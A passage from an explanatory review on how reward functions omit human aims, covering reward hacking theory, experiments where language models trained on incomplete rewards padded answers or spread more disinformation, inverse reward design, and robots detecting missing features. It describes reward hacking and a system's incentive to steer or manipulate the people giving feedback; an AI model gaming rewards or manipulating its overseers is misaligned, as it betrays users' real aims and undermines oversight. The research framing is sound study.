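| Good: the shortest route that avoids green | −10.8 |

A reward function that depends only on the situation and the action cannot give the same step both a positive and a negative number. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people are rating how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour, a quantity called the advantage:

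$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Q* is the expected return if the learner takes action *a* and then follows its usual policy π, and *V* is the expected return if it follows π from the start. An alright step has a positive advantage for a bad dog and a negative one for a good dog. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, because the advantage is zero when a dog repeats its usual alright step, yet the workers who rated that dog gave the lowest ratings. They may have been comparing the dog's path with the route they wanted, or losing patience.

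The workers' aim was the same throughout, and a reward function could express it, but using their ratings as the reward would misrepresent that aim. Earlier systems that did this often learned to repeat a cycle of actions that kept earning praise. The team's algorithm, COACH, instead treats ratings as estimates of the advantage, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

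Sometimes a person's aim changes. The person who watched Eureka's humanoid asked for a higher torso only after seeing the duck walk, and may have had no preference about torso height before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences later change through learning, reflection, drift or deliberate effort. If the person has only learned more, a designer can aim for what they would want if well informed, but if their values have changed, it is unclear whether to follow the old values or the new ones.

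The four losses all require a settled intention to compare with the template, so they don't describe this case well. A designer could add a symbol for the person's current request, so that the reward changes when the person changes their mind. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that adds up rewards across requests then has a reason to influence what the person requests. For example, if a robot earns a reward of 1 for a coffee trip that takes three steps and the same reward for tidying an office in 30 steps, it gains by persuading the office worker to ask for coffee more often.

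### Values a person will not trade

An aggregation gap arises when someone puts one value strictly before another, because a sum with finite weights generally cannot express that priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses lexicographic utility, an ordered list of numbers in which the second counts only when the first is tied. The paper applies it to agents that must be useful but also let people shut them down.

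If "never enter unannounced" took strict priority over fast delivery, the robot would no longer barge in to save time. But a real robot may misjudge whether its knock was loud enough, so every trip carries some risk of breaking the rule. Staying in the kitchen carries none, so it would score better on the first priority, and the office worker would get no coffee. To avoid this, the designer would have to treat very small risks as ties, and would therefore still have to choose a number for how small a risk must be.

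Other people have no order of priority to state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank the two. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but this person has no weights to give. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that maximising a single number is the better general approach.

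The usual fix is to keep a separate number for each value. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good on every number and better on at least one. Otherwise the system reports that it cannot rank the options and leaves the choice to the person. That is reasonable for a decision like whether to emigrate, but a robot that has to act every second would interrupt the person too often.

One objection is that agents with such gaps can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose someone cannot rank A against B, or B against a slightly worse version of A. They might swap A for B, then B for the worse A, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that the agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent then needs to remember what it has turned down, but it doesn't need a complete ranking.

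Context can also supply the missing scale. Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade off values like quality and cost, and that a single reward can be adequate there. The same is probably true of most office errands.

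### Whether a full description of the outcome is enough

Many of the repairs above add a fact to the description of what happened, such as "somebody answered" or "the boss was away". Philosophers disagree about whether adding facts can always work.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that rankings leave out something essential, because a preference records that one option is better than another but not why. It therefore gives little guidance about new options. Edelman and colleagues add that people who disagree about free speech can exchange reasons and sometimes change their minds, whereas a system given only their rankings has no access to those reasons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The review selected papers by following citations to four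 well-known works, mostly about learning from human feedback, so its sample probably overstates how common these practices are.

The opposing view comes from a project in moral philosophy called consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that the outcome of an act can include everything that would be true if someone performed it, such as the fact that they broke a promise and their motive for doing so. One can turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes by placing, for each choice, the outcomes of the acts the theory permits above those of the acts it forbids. The rule "choose an outcome that no alternative outranks" then permits and forbids the same acts as the original theory. *Consequentializing moral theories* argues that this is possible for any plausible moral theory.

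The ranking of outcomes may have to differ from person to person. Many people think Abe shouldn't break his promise even to stop two others from breaking theirs. For Abe, the outcome in which he keeps his promise must therefore rank higher, even though more promises are broken overall. A designer does something similar by penalising a robot for its own unannounced entries but not for others'.

Critics have three main objections to representing moral theories as rankings of outcomes. Campbell Brown argues that some theories have the wrong structure. No ordinary ranking can match a theory on which all the available acts are wrong, because at least one of a finite number of options is always unbeaten. Defenders reply that such theories are implausible, or that rankings may go round in a circle. Other critics call the method a gimmick because it only relabels the original verdicts. Some defenders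 accept this and use the method for convenience, for example to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. The third objection is that outcomes with broken promises rank low because breaking promises is wrong, so the ranking cannot explain the wrongness. Defenders who take the ranking to be the real explanation answer that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer outcomes.

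*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* considers it more important to ask whether we should consequentialize a theory than whether we can. For someone designing a reward, the practical difficulty is that consequentializing requires knowing the theory's verdicts first, and an engineer who already knew the right act in every situation could teach it to the robot directly. Defenders of outcomes therefore have to show that a reasonably short list of detectable facts gives the right ranking in cases that nobody has judged yet. Without limits on how outcomes are described, a utility function can fit anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one that assigns 1 to exactly what the person did and presumably 0 to everything else, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing useful.

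Anyone who claims that reward templates leave out reasons has to show that representing reasons changes what a system does in a way that extra symbols could not. Suppose people knock to avoid intruding, and a robot comes to a recording studio with a red light on. A reward for knocking would lead the robot to spoil the recording, and someone who knows the reason for the custom can see why that is wrong. But a designer could replace "knocked" with "disturbed someone" and penalize that, which is also a fact about the outcome. In this example, the reason helps the designer find the right symbol, and the reward doesn't need to represent the reason itself.

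The case for reasons is therefore strongest as advice on choosing a vocabulary and extending it to new situations. So far it rests mostly on argument, and Edelman and colleagues describe their structured models of value as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Incomparable values are a harder problem for the opposing view, because describing two options more fully doesn't give a person a ranking they lack.

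### The coffee requests in each template

The table below assumes that the translator makes no mistakes and that the simulator provides the positions of objects and the robot's hand, but nothing about mood.

| Request | Reward code | Reward machine | Weighted features | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on my desk | Yes | Yes, as an event | Yes, with a feature for where the cup ends up | Yes, if the judge can see where the cup ends up |
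| Keep it away from the laptop | Yes, with a penalty of a chosen size | Yes, as a limit that the robot must never cross | Yes, but the robot can trade distance for other features | Yes, but other criteria can outweigh it |
| Knock before entering | Only with a memory | Yes, with a knock detector | Only if someone adds "entered without knocking" | Yes, if a log or video shows both events in order |
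| Carry it carefully | One measurable sense, such as tilt | One sense, with a threshold | Several senses, with weights learned from choices | In words, but the judge decides what they mean |
| Come back later if my guest is upset | No, because mood is missing | The rule, but not the mood | No, because mood is missing | In words, if the judge can recognise the mood |

With reliable data on the guest's mood, reward code without a memory could handle the last request too. A large enough penalty for entering while the guest was upset would make the robot wait, and the reward for delivery would still give it an incentive to return.

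## What optimisation does to an aim the reward omits

A robot may serve an aim quite well for a while even if its reward function omits that aim. Suppose an office robot divides ten units of effort a day among deliveries, tidying and helping visitors. Each activity is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The true value is the sum of all three square roots, but the reward function includes only deliveries and tidying.

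| Deliveries | Tidying | Visitors | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 20 | 20 | −30 | 8.94 | −21.06 |

If the robot starts by spending eight units of effort on visitors, moving some of them to deliveries and tidying raises both the reward and the true value. The true value peaks at the equal split. Beyond that point, each unit moved still raises the reward but lowers the true value, because the loss to visitors is larger than the gain from the other activities. When the robot maximises its reward, it spends nothing on visitors, and the true value is lower than at the start.

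In the first four rows the visitors' share cannot go below zero, which limits the loss. In the last row it can, so the robot can take effort from visitors, for example by getting them to carry boxes. Each unit it takes lowers the true value by 1. The reward keeps rising however much the robot takes, so the true value can fall without limit.

### Draining the attributes that earn nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a shared constraint limits how much of them can exist at once. The reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot changes the world gradually, and the reward converges to its highest attainable level.

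If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and get more reward, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem concerns how bad things get. Pick any level of true value *u*, however low. The robot will eventually push the true value down to *u* or below, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when the set

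$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. Here *s* is a state of the world, *U* is its true value, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that the state is possible. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to guarantee this.

Without this condition, more optimisation can eventually make up for the harm of omitting the visitors. Suppose that taking *d* units from them reduced the true value by only √*d* instead of *d*. The true value would be √(20 + 2*d*) − √*d*, which falls to 3.16 when the robot takes ten units and then rises without limit.

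Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. When the system was rewarded for revenue and engagement, the true value rose, levelled off and then fell. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

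The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely, but real training runs stop. It also doesn't give the speed of the decline, and many omitted aims can only fall so far.

### When a shorter reward can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for incomplete rewards that are safe no matter how hard a system optimises them. They call a reward function hackable if some policy change increases the return it measures while decreasing the return under the true reward.

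Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot must either clean or leave each room, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable. Omitting the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning only the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms cleaned.

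Even the two-room reward becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random what to clean. Cleaning only the kitchen earns no reward and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the whole house one day in six, and nothing on the other days, earns an average reward of 0.33 and has an average true value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the reward but halves the true value.

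Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If a robot may use any random policy, an unhackable reward must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same return. The argument for policies that may toss a coin at the start of a run goes like this:

1. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Mix them by playing the best one some fraction of the time.
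2. For any other policy, find the fraction that matches its true return and the fraction that matches its return under the incomplete reward. For cleaning only the kitchen, these are 1/3 and 0.
3. If the two fractions differ, choose one between them, such as 1/6. That mixture is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the reward is hackable.
4. An unhackable reward must therefore give matching fractions for every policy, which means that it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

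The result holds even when we consider only policies that come close to maximising the incomplete reward. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, some unhackable reward with a different ranking does exist. But most training methods adjust the probabilities of actions continuously, so they search far more than a finite list.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with low reward and high true value even if training would never find them, such as one that solves climate change when the task is to learn to wash dishes. Training on a hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made faulty rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

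Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. A reward that correlates with the true one counts as hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than some reference policy. If the reference is the office robot's own starting point, with eight units on visitors, the robot does worse after maximising its reward. If it had started with 9.5 units on visitors, its true value would have risen from 4.08 to 4.47, despite the omission.

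### Training on deliberately incomplete rewards

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built an incomplete reward on purpose. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. They then tested it on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
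| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the collapse came from missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end of the reply, and replies could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Because the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, the model filled the space and the limit cut off the answer. The tokens were a shared resource, and the answer lost its share of them much as the visitors lost theirs.

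Sahoo and Shenk also argue that giving no answer is the best policy under this reward. Under their assumptions, though, an equally long reply that includes an answer is just as good, so the shortage of space probably matters more. They didn't test the trained model with a higher limit, which would show whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

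The resource can be money, as when *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated business and restocked onions. When training rewarded each morning's decision separately, that reward rose but the value of the business over 90 days fell. The reward left out costs that arose because onion orders shared trucks and working capital with other products, and because one day's stock affected spoilage on the next. Scoring the whole 90 days included those costs.

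In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), two language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose one message from each pair, and the models learned from the winning messages and the audience's comments. The instructions asked for truthfulness, but nothing in the training rewarded it. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems.

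| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

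El and Zou report the fifth row as a 188.6% increase, which sounds more dramatic than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the last row, by contrast, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Omitting truthfulness from a reward therefore doesn't always reduce it. The effect depends on whether false claims win over the audience, which seems to vary with the model and the task.

Training on an incomplete reward can also fail before it produces much of what the reward does measure. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a model that used tools to answer questions was rewarded only for how much its answer overlapped with the correct one. It collapsed into making needless tool calls, and the run ended at around step 600. Rubrics have a related problem. *MetaRubric* found that training reward could rise while, according to stronger judges, the replies met fewer of the criteria.

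### Omitted aims that do not compete

An omission does little harm if pursuing the stated aim also serves the missing one, or at least doesn't hinder it. In the tidiness example, a robot rewarded only for tidiness keeps the office quiet as long as the tidy option is also the quiet one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point that when a language model's reward leaves something open, the training data and the model's existing tendencies determine which behaviour the reward reinforces.

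Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied an aim that hardly competes with the stated one. They trained a model to answer questions and say how confident it was. One version received a reward only for correct answers, and another received

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and actual accuracy.

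| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what it would be if the model always claimed to be certain. Its calibration still improved on the training task, but only because the model was right more often. On other tasks its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

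Adding the missing aim lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, stating confidence *p* maximises the expected reward, which is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't raise its expected reward by giving a worse answer that is easier to be sure about. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) similarly gives a reward of 1 for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question.

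Leaving something out of a reward can sometimes help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training. In a simple case, this method pushes up each output in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 on 60% of attempts, an excellent one worth 1 on 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. The average reward is 0.31, so the push is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for the excellent one. Training can get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time, and it can reach excellent ones sooner if the reward gives mediocre answers no credit.

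Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, though they also found in experiments that partial credit can slow training. They also show that errors about very improbable outputs have little effect within a limited training time. Omitting an aim may therefore do no harm until training makes the behaviour that violates it more likely.

### Stopping early

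If the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, one remedy is to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so there is at most one best place to stop.

Finding the peak requires a measure of the true value, because the training reward keeps rising after it. Even a separate measure may not clearly show the decline. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a score of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Based on their test results, that score would have averaged about 0.10 before training and 0.035 afterwards, a small drop even though the model had almost stopped answering.

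### Updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other main remedy is to change the reward as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person rewards whichever attributes would add the most true value per unit of resources. In the office, these are deliveries and tidying at first. If the robot has moved to 4.5 units each on deliveries and tidying and 1 on visitors, another unit is worth about 0.24 on either of the first two and 0.5 on visitors, so the person should now reward helping visitors.

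Each update provably leads to an improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough and wastes nothing. If the robot is wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the robot could also hold every unrewarded attribute constant, repeated updates would reach the best possible state, but that requires protecting attributes nobody has listed.

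The person also has to notice that the visitors are going short. Automatic checks can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied their success-based warnings to simulated running, which has no clear point of success, the warnings made the revisions worse. People can misjudge too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the concern that a system may have an incentive to manipulate the people giving it feedback, or may learn to exploit their errors.

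### Treating the reward as evidence

A robot can also treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here *w̃* is the set of weights the designer wrote down, *w*\* is the set they wanted, and *M̃* is the training environment. The expectation is the average true reward of the runs that *w̃* produces in *M̃*, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of *w*\* from *w̃*.

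Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot in a grid world whose designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target but forgot about lava. The training maps had no lava, so any weight on it would have led to the same behaviour there, and the designer's weight of zero is no evidence that lava is safe. If the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely and plans using their average, 0, it will drive straight across the lava. The researchers had it plan for the worst plausible weights instead, and it went round the lava.

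In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw numbers describing each square. It still avoided most of the lava, because those numbers differed from anything in training. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known types, and so could label lava as the target. The method can therefore compensate for a missing label if the raw data still contain the difference.

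The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also works only if the candidates include the true reward or something close to it. In these experiments every candidate was a weighted sum, so uncertainty about the weights would not reveal a missing rule about the order of events.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Merker and colleagues have a robot do this, and it learns the true reward faster than with ordinary questions. But their method starts from a list of which features the original reward left unclear, so any mistake in that list carries over into the robot's questions.

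## Detecting that something is missing

Behaviour that makes little sense under any reward the template can express is a useful sign that the template leaves out an aim. Better questions about uncertain weights won't reveal such an aim.

### Behaviour that no reward explains

Suppose the robot can take three routes to the desk. The only feature in its template is speed, which can only count in a route's favour. The fastest route scores 2, the middle one 1 and the slowest 0. The office worker sends the robot by the slowest route five mornings in a row because the other two pass a colleague who hates interruptions.

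The usual model of such choices extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}}$$

β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the highest-scoring route. The table gives the probability of five identical choices.

| β | Slowest route, five times | Fastest route, five times |
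|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| 0.5 | 0.00022 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.000006 | 0.13 |

The five slow trips are about 700 times as probable at β = 0 as at β = 1. Chance accounts for the office worker's choices better than speed does, so the template does not explain them.

Many methods fix β in advance, which forces the robot to treat every choice as evidence about the weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead has the robot infer β together with the weights. The method fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions. If the most probable β is low for every set of weights, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

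The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the person's input and carry on. Ignoring the input prevents the robot from learning something false, but also throws away the evidence that something is missing.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The template had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the template had no feature, confidence was low whatever the weights.

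A push on a moving arm contains less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to interpret it at once. For pushes, the team estimates β from wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

The person's push is *u*, and *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant *k* is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the smallest push that would lower the cup a certain distance is 3 units straight down. A person who lowers it that far with a push of 3.2 units was probably trying to lower it. If the person instead pushes mostly sideways with 5 units and lowers the cup by the same amount, they were probably trying to do something else, and the estimate of β is about 13 times smaller.

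To learn what counts as a low estimate of confidence, the team first recorded 12 more people giving pushes whose purpose was known. They then had participants correct a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the template lacked the relevant feature, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the template had the feature, the two did about equally well.

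Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't report that the robot completed the task any better. That makes sense, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can learn to disregard a push meant to correct the angle, but it can't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Good fits that hide a gap

In one version of the experiment, people started from a different position and again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of their routes happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. The missing feature, distance from the body, was correlated with a listed one, distance from the laptop, like quiet and tidiness in the cleaning example. Other people moved the cup straight over the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low. The robot could detect that a feature was missing only from routes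 that separated the two.

A richer template can make gaps harder to detect. Suppose the template in the three-route example also allowed a negative weight on speed. The slowest route would then have the highest score, and the probability of the five choices at β = 1 would rise from 0.000006 to 0.13. The robot would infer that the office worker likes slow deliveries and see no sign of the colleague. A neural network that scores whole videos has far more ways to fit a person's choices with a wrong explanation like this one.

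Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that, with an expressive template, a different reward may explain each choice a person makes even when no single reward explains them all. Only a large and varied set of choices will then reveal the poor fit. Richer templates that repair known gaps therefore make the remaining gaps harder to detect through poor fit.

### Poor fits that have another cause

The opposite mistake also occurred in the study. The template included the cup's distance from the table, added up over the whole trip, so the best route lowered the cup almost to the table immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which was inefficient by that measure. The robot couldn't clearly identify the right weights from one demonstration, but it could from all 12. The template had a term for what people wanted, but its mathematical definition didn't match how people naturally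 do the task.

Poor fit can also mean that the robot has misjudged which options the person had. Suppose a trolley had blocked the two faster routes all week. The office worker would have had only one route available, so the robot could learn nothing about their preferences from the five choices. If the robot didn't know about the trolley, it would calculate the same probabilities as before and wrongly suspect that its template was incomplete.

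Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This time the robot's explanation fits, so the robot has no sign of an error.

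A robot can easily detect that it has misjudged a person's options if the person does something it thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot then fall back on a safe policy. They concentrate on the harder case, in which the person's choice looks possible to the robot. In one grid world, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava, so it inferred badly wrong weights.

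Many such mistakes did no damage. In tests with random sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of error the team defined, because the robot usually ended up with the same best policy. In the worst cases, though, the person's choice was the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot thought they had, so the robot learned something close to the opposite of what the person wanted.

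*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof assumes a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result is a bound on the average error:

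$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. On the right, *D* measures how far the person's actual behaviour π\* is from the assumed behaviour π̃, so halving *D* halves the bound. The proof requires the log-probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, to form a single hill with enough curvature, which *c* measures. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

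Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The computer had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways, so a computer that assumed expert flying would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model.

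A better model of people should therefore reduce false alarms about the template. It cannot reveal a missing feature by itself, because the theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. A low β, like unexplained variation in preference data, is a sign that something is wrong, but a designer cannot tell from it whether the problem is in the template, the person's performance or the robot's model of the person's options.

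### Teaching a feature after low confidence

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues have the robot update its weights as usual if the confidence β is above a threshold when a person corrects it. If β is below the threshold, the robot stops and asks for the feature traces described earlier.

The method relies on the person knowing what they were trying to correct. Someone who has just pushed a cup away from a laptop probably knows, but someone who only felt that the robot wasn't being careful may not.

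The team tried six features, including one for personal space that extends further in front of a person than to the side. Simple distances were easy to demonstrate, but a feature that discouraged the arm from passing between two objects also needed numerical ratings for some traces.

When they trained a feature on both object positions and the orientation of the robot's hand, the network picked up accidental correlations between them. So they used only positions for some features and only orientation for others. This meant someone had to know in advance which kind of data the missing feature depended on, which is awkward for a method meant to discover features nobody anticipated.

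### Asking about neglected features

A feature can also be on the list but get too little attention from the person teaching the robot. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may let it pass at various distances from a laptop, even though they care about the laptop. In May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, modelled this by giving each feature its own β:

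$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Only the product of β and *w* affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (*w* = 0) and one who cares but isn't paying attention to it (β = 0) produce the same kind of demonstrations. More demonstrations given with the same lack of attention won't distinguish the two people, but asking them might.

The system works in four steps:

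1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the cup tilts by two or three degrees on every trip but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 80 centimetres, the person probably controlled the tilt and not the distance.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated people who did or did not attend to each feature, since a normal amount of variation for one feature may be a lot for another.
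3. It tells the person which features are unclear, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
4. It learns from both sets of demonstrations but relies on each set mainly for the features that the person attended to in it.

Merker and colleagues tested the third and fourth steps with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot either requested more demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far, or named the unclear feature. On a normalised scale, the reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it requested demonstrations without comment and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned.

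These changes are small, and most of the difference came from the fourth step. When the team applied the same weighting to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature still affected what people did, since they overwhelmingly reported emphasising it. People who had watched the robot often emphasised the wrong feature.

The explanation in this study always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find that feature on its own. In simulation, the robot had to find the feature itself and still learned faster than when it asked about features at random.

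In October, Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions* replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two trips. The robot starts with its features sorted into three groups. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. It then asks about the pairs of trips for which an answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and the trips in these pairs differ mostly in the neglected features.

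In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the simulated teacher had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, starting from the three groups and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and combining the two improved it more than either did alone.

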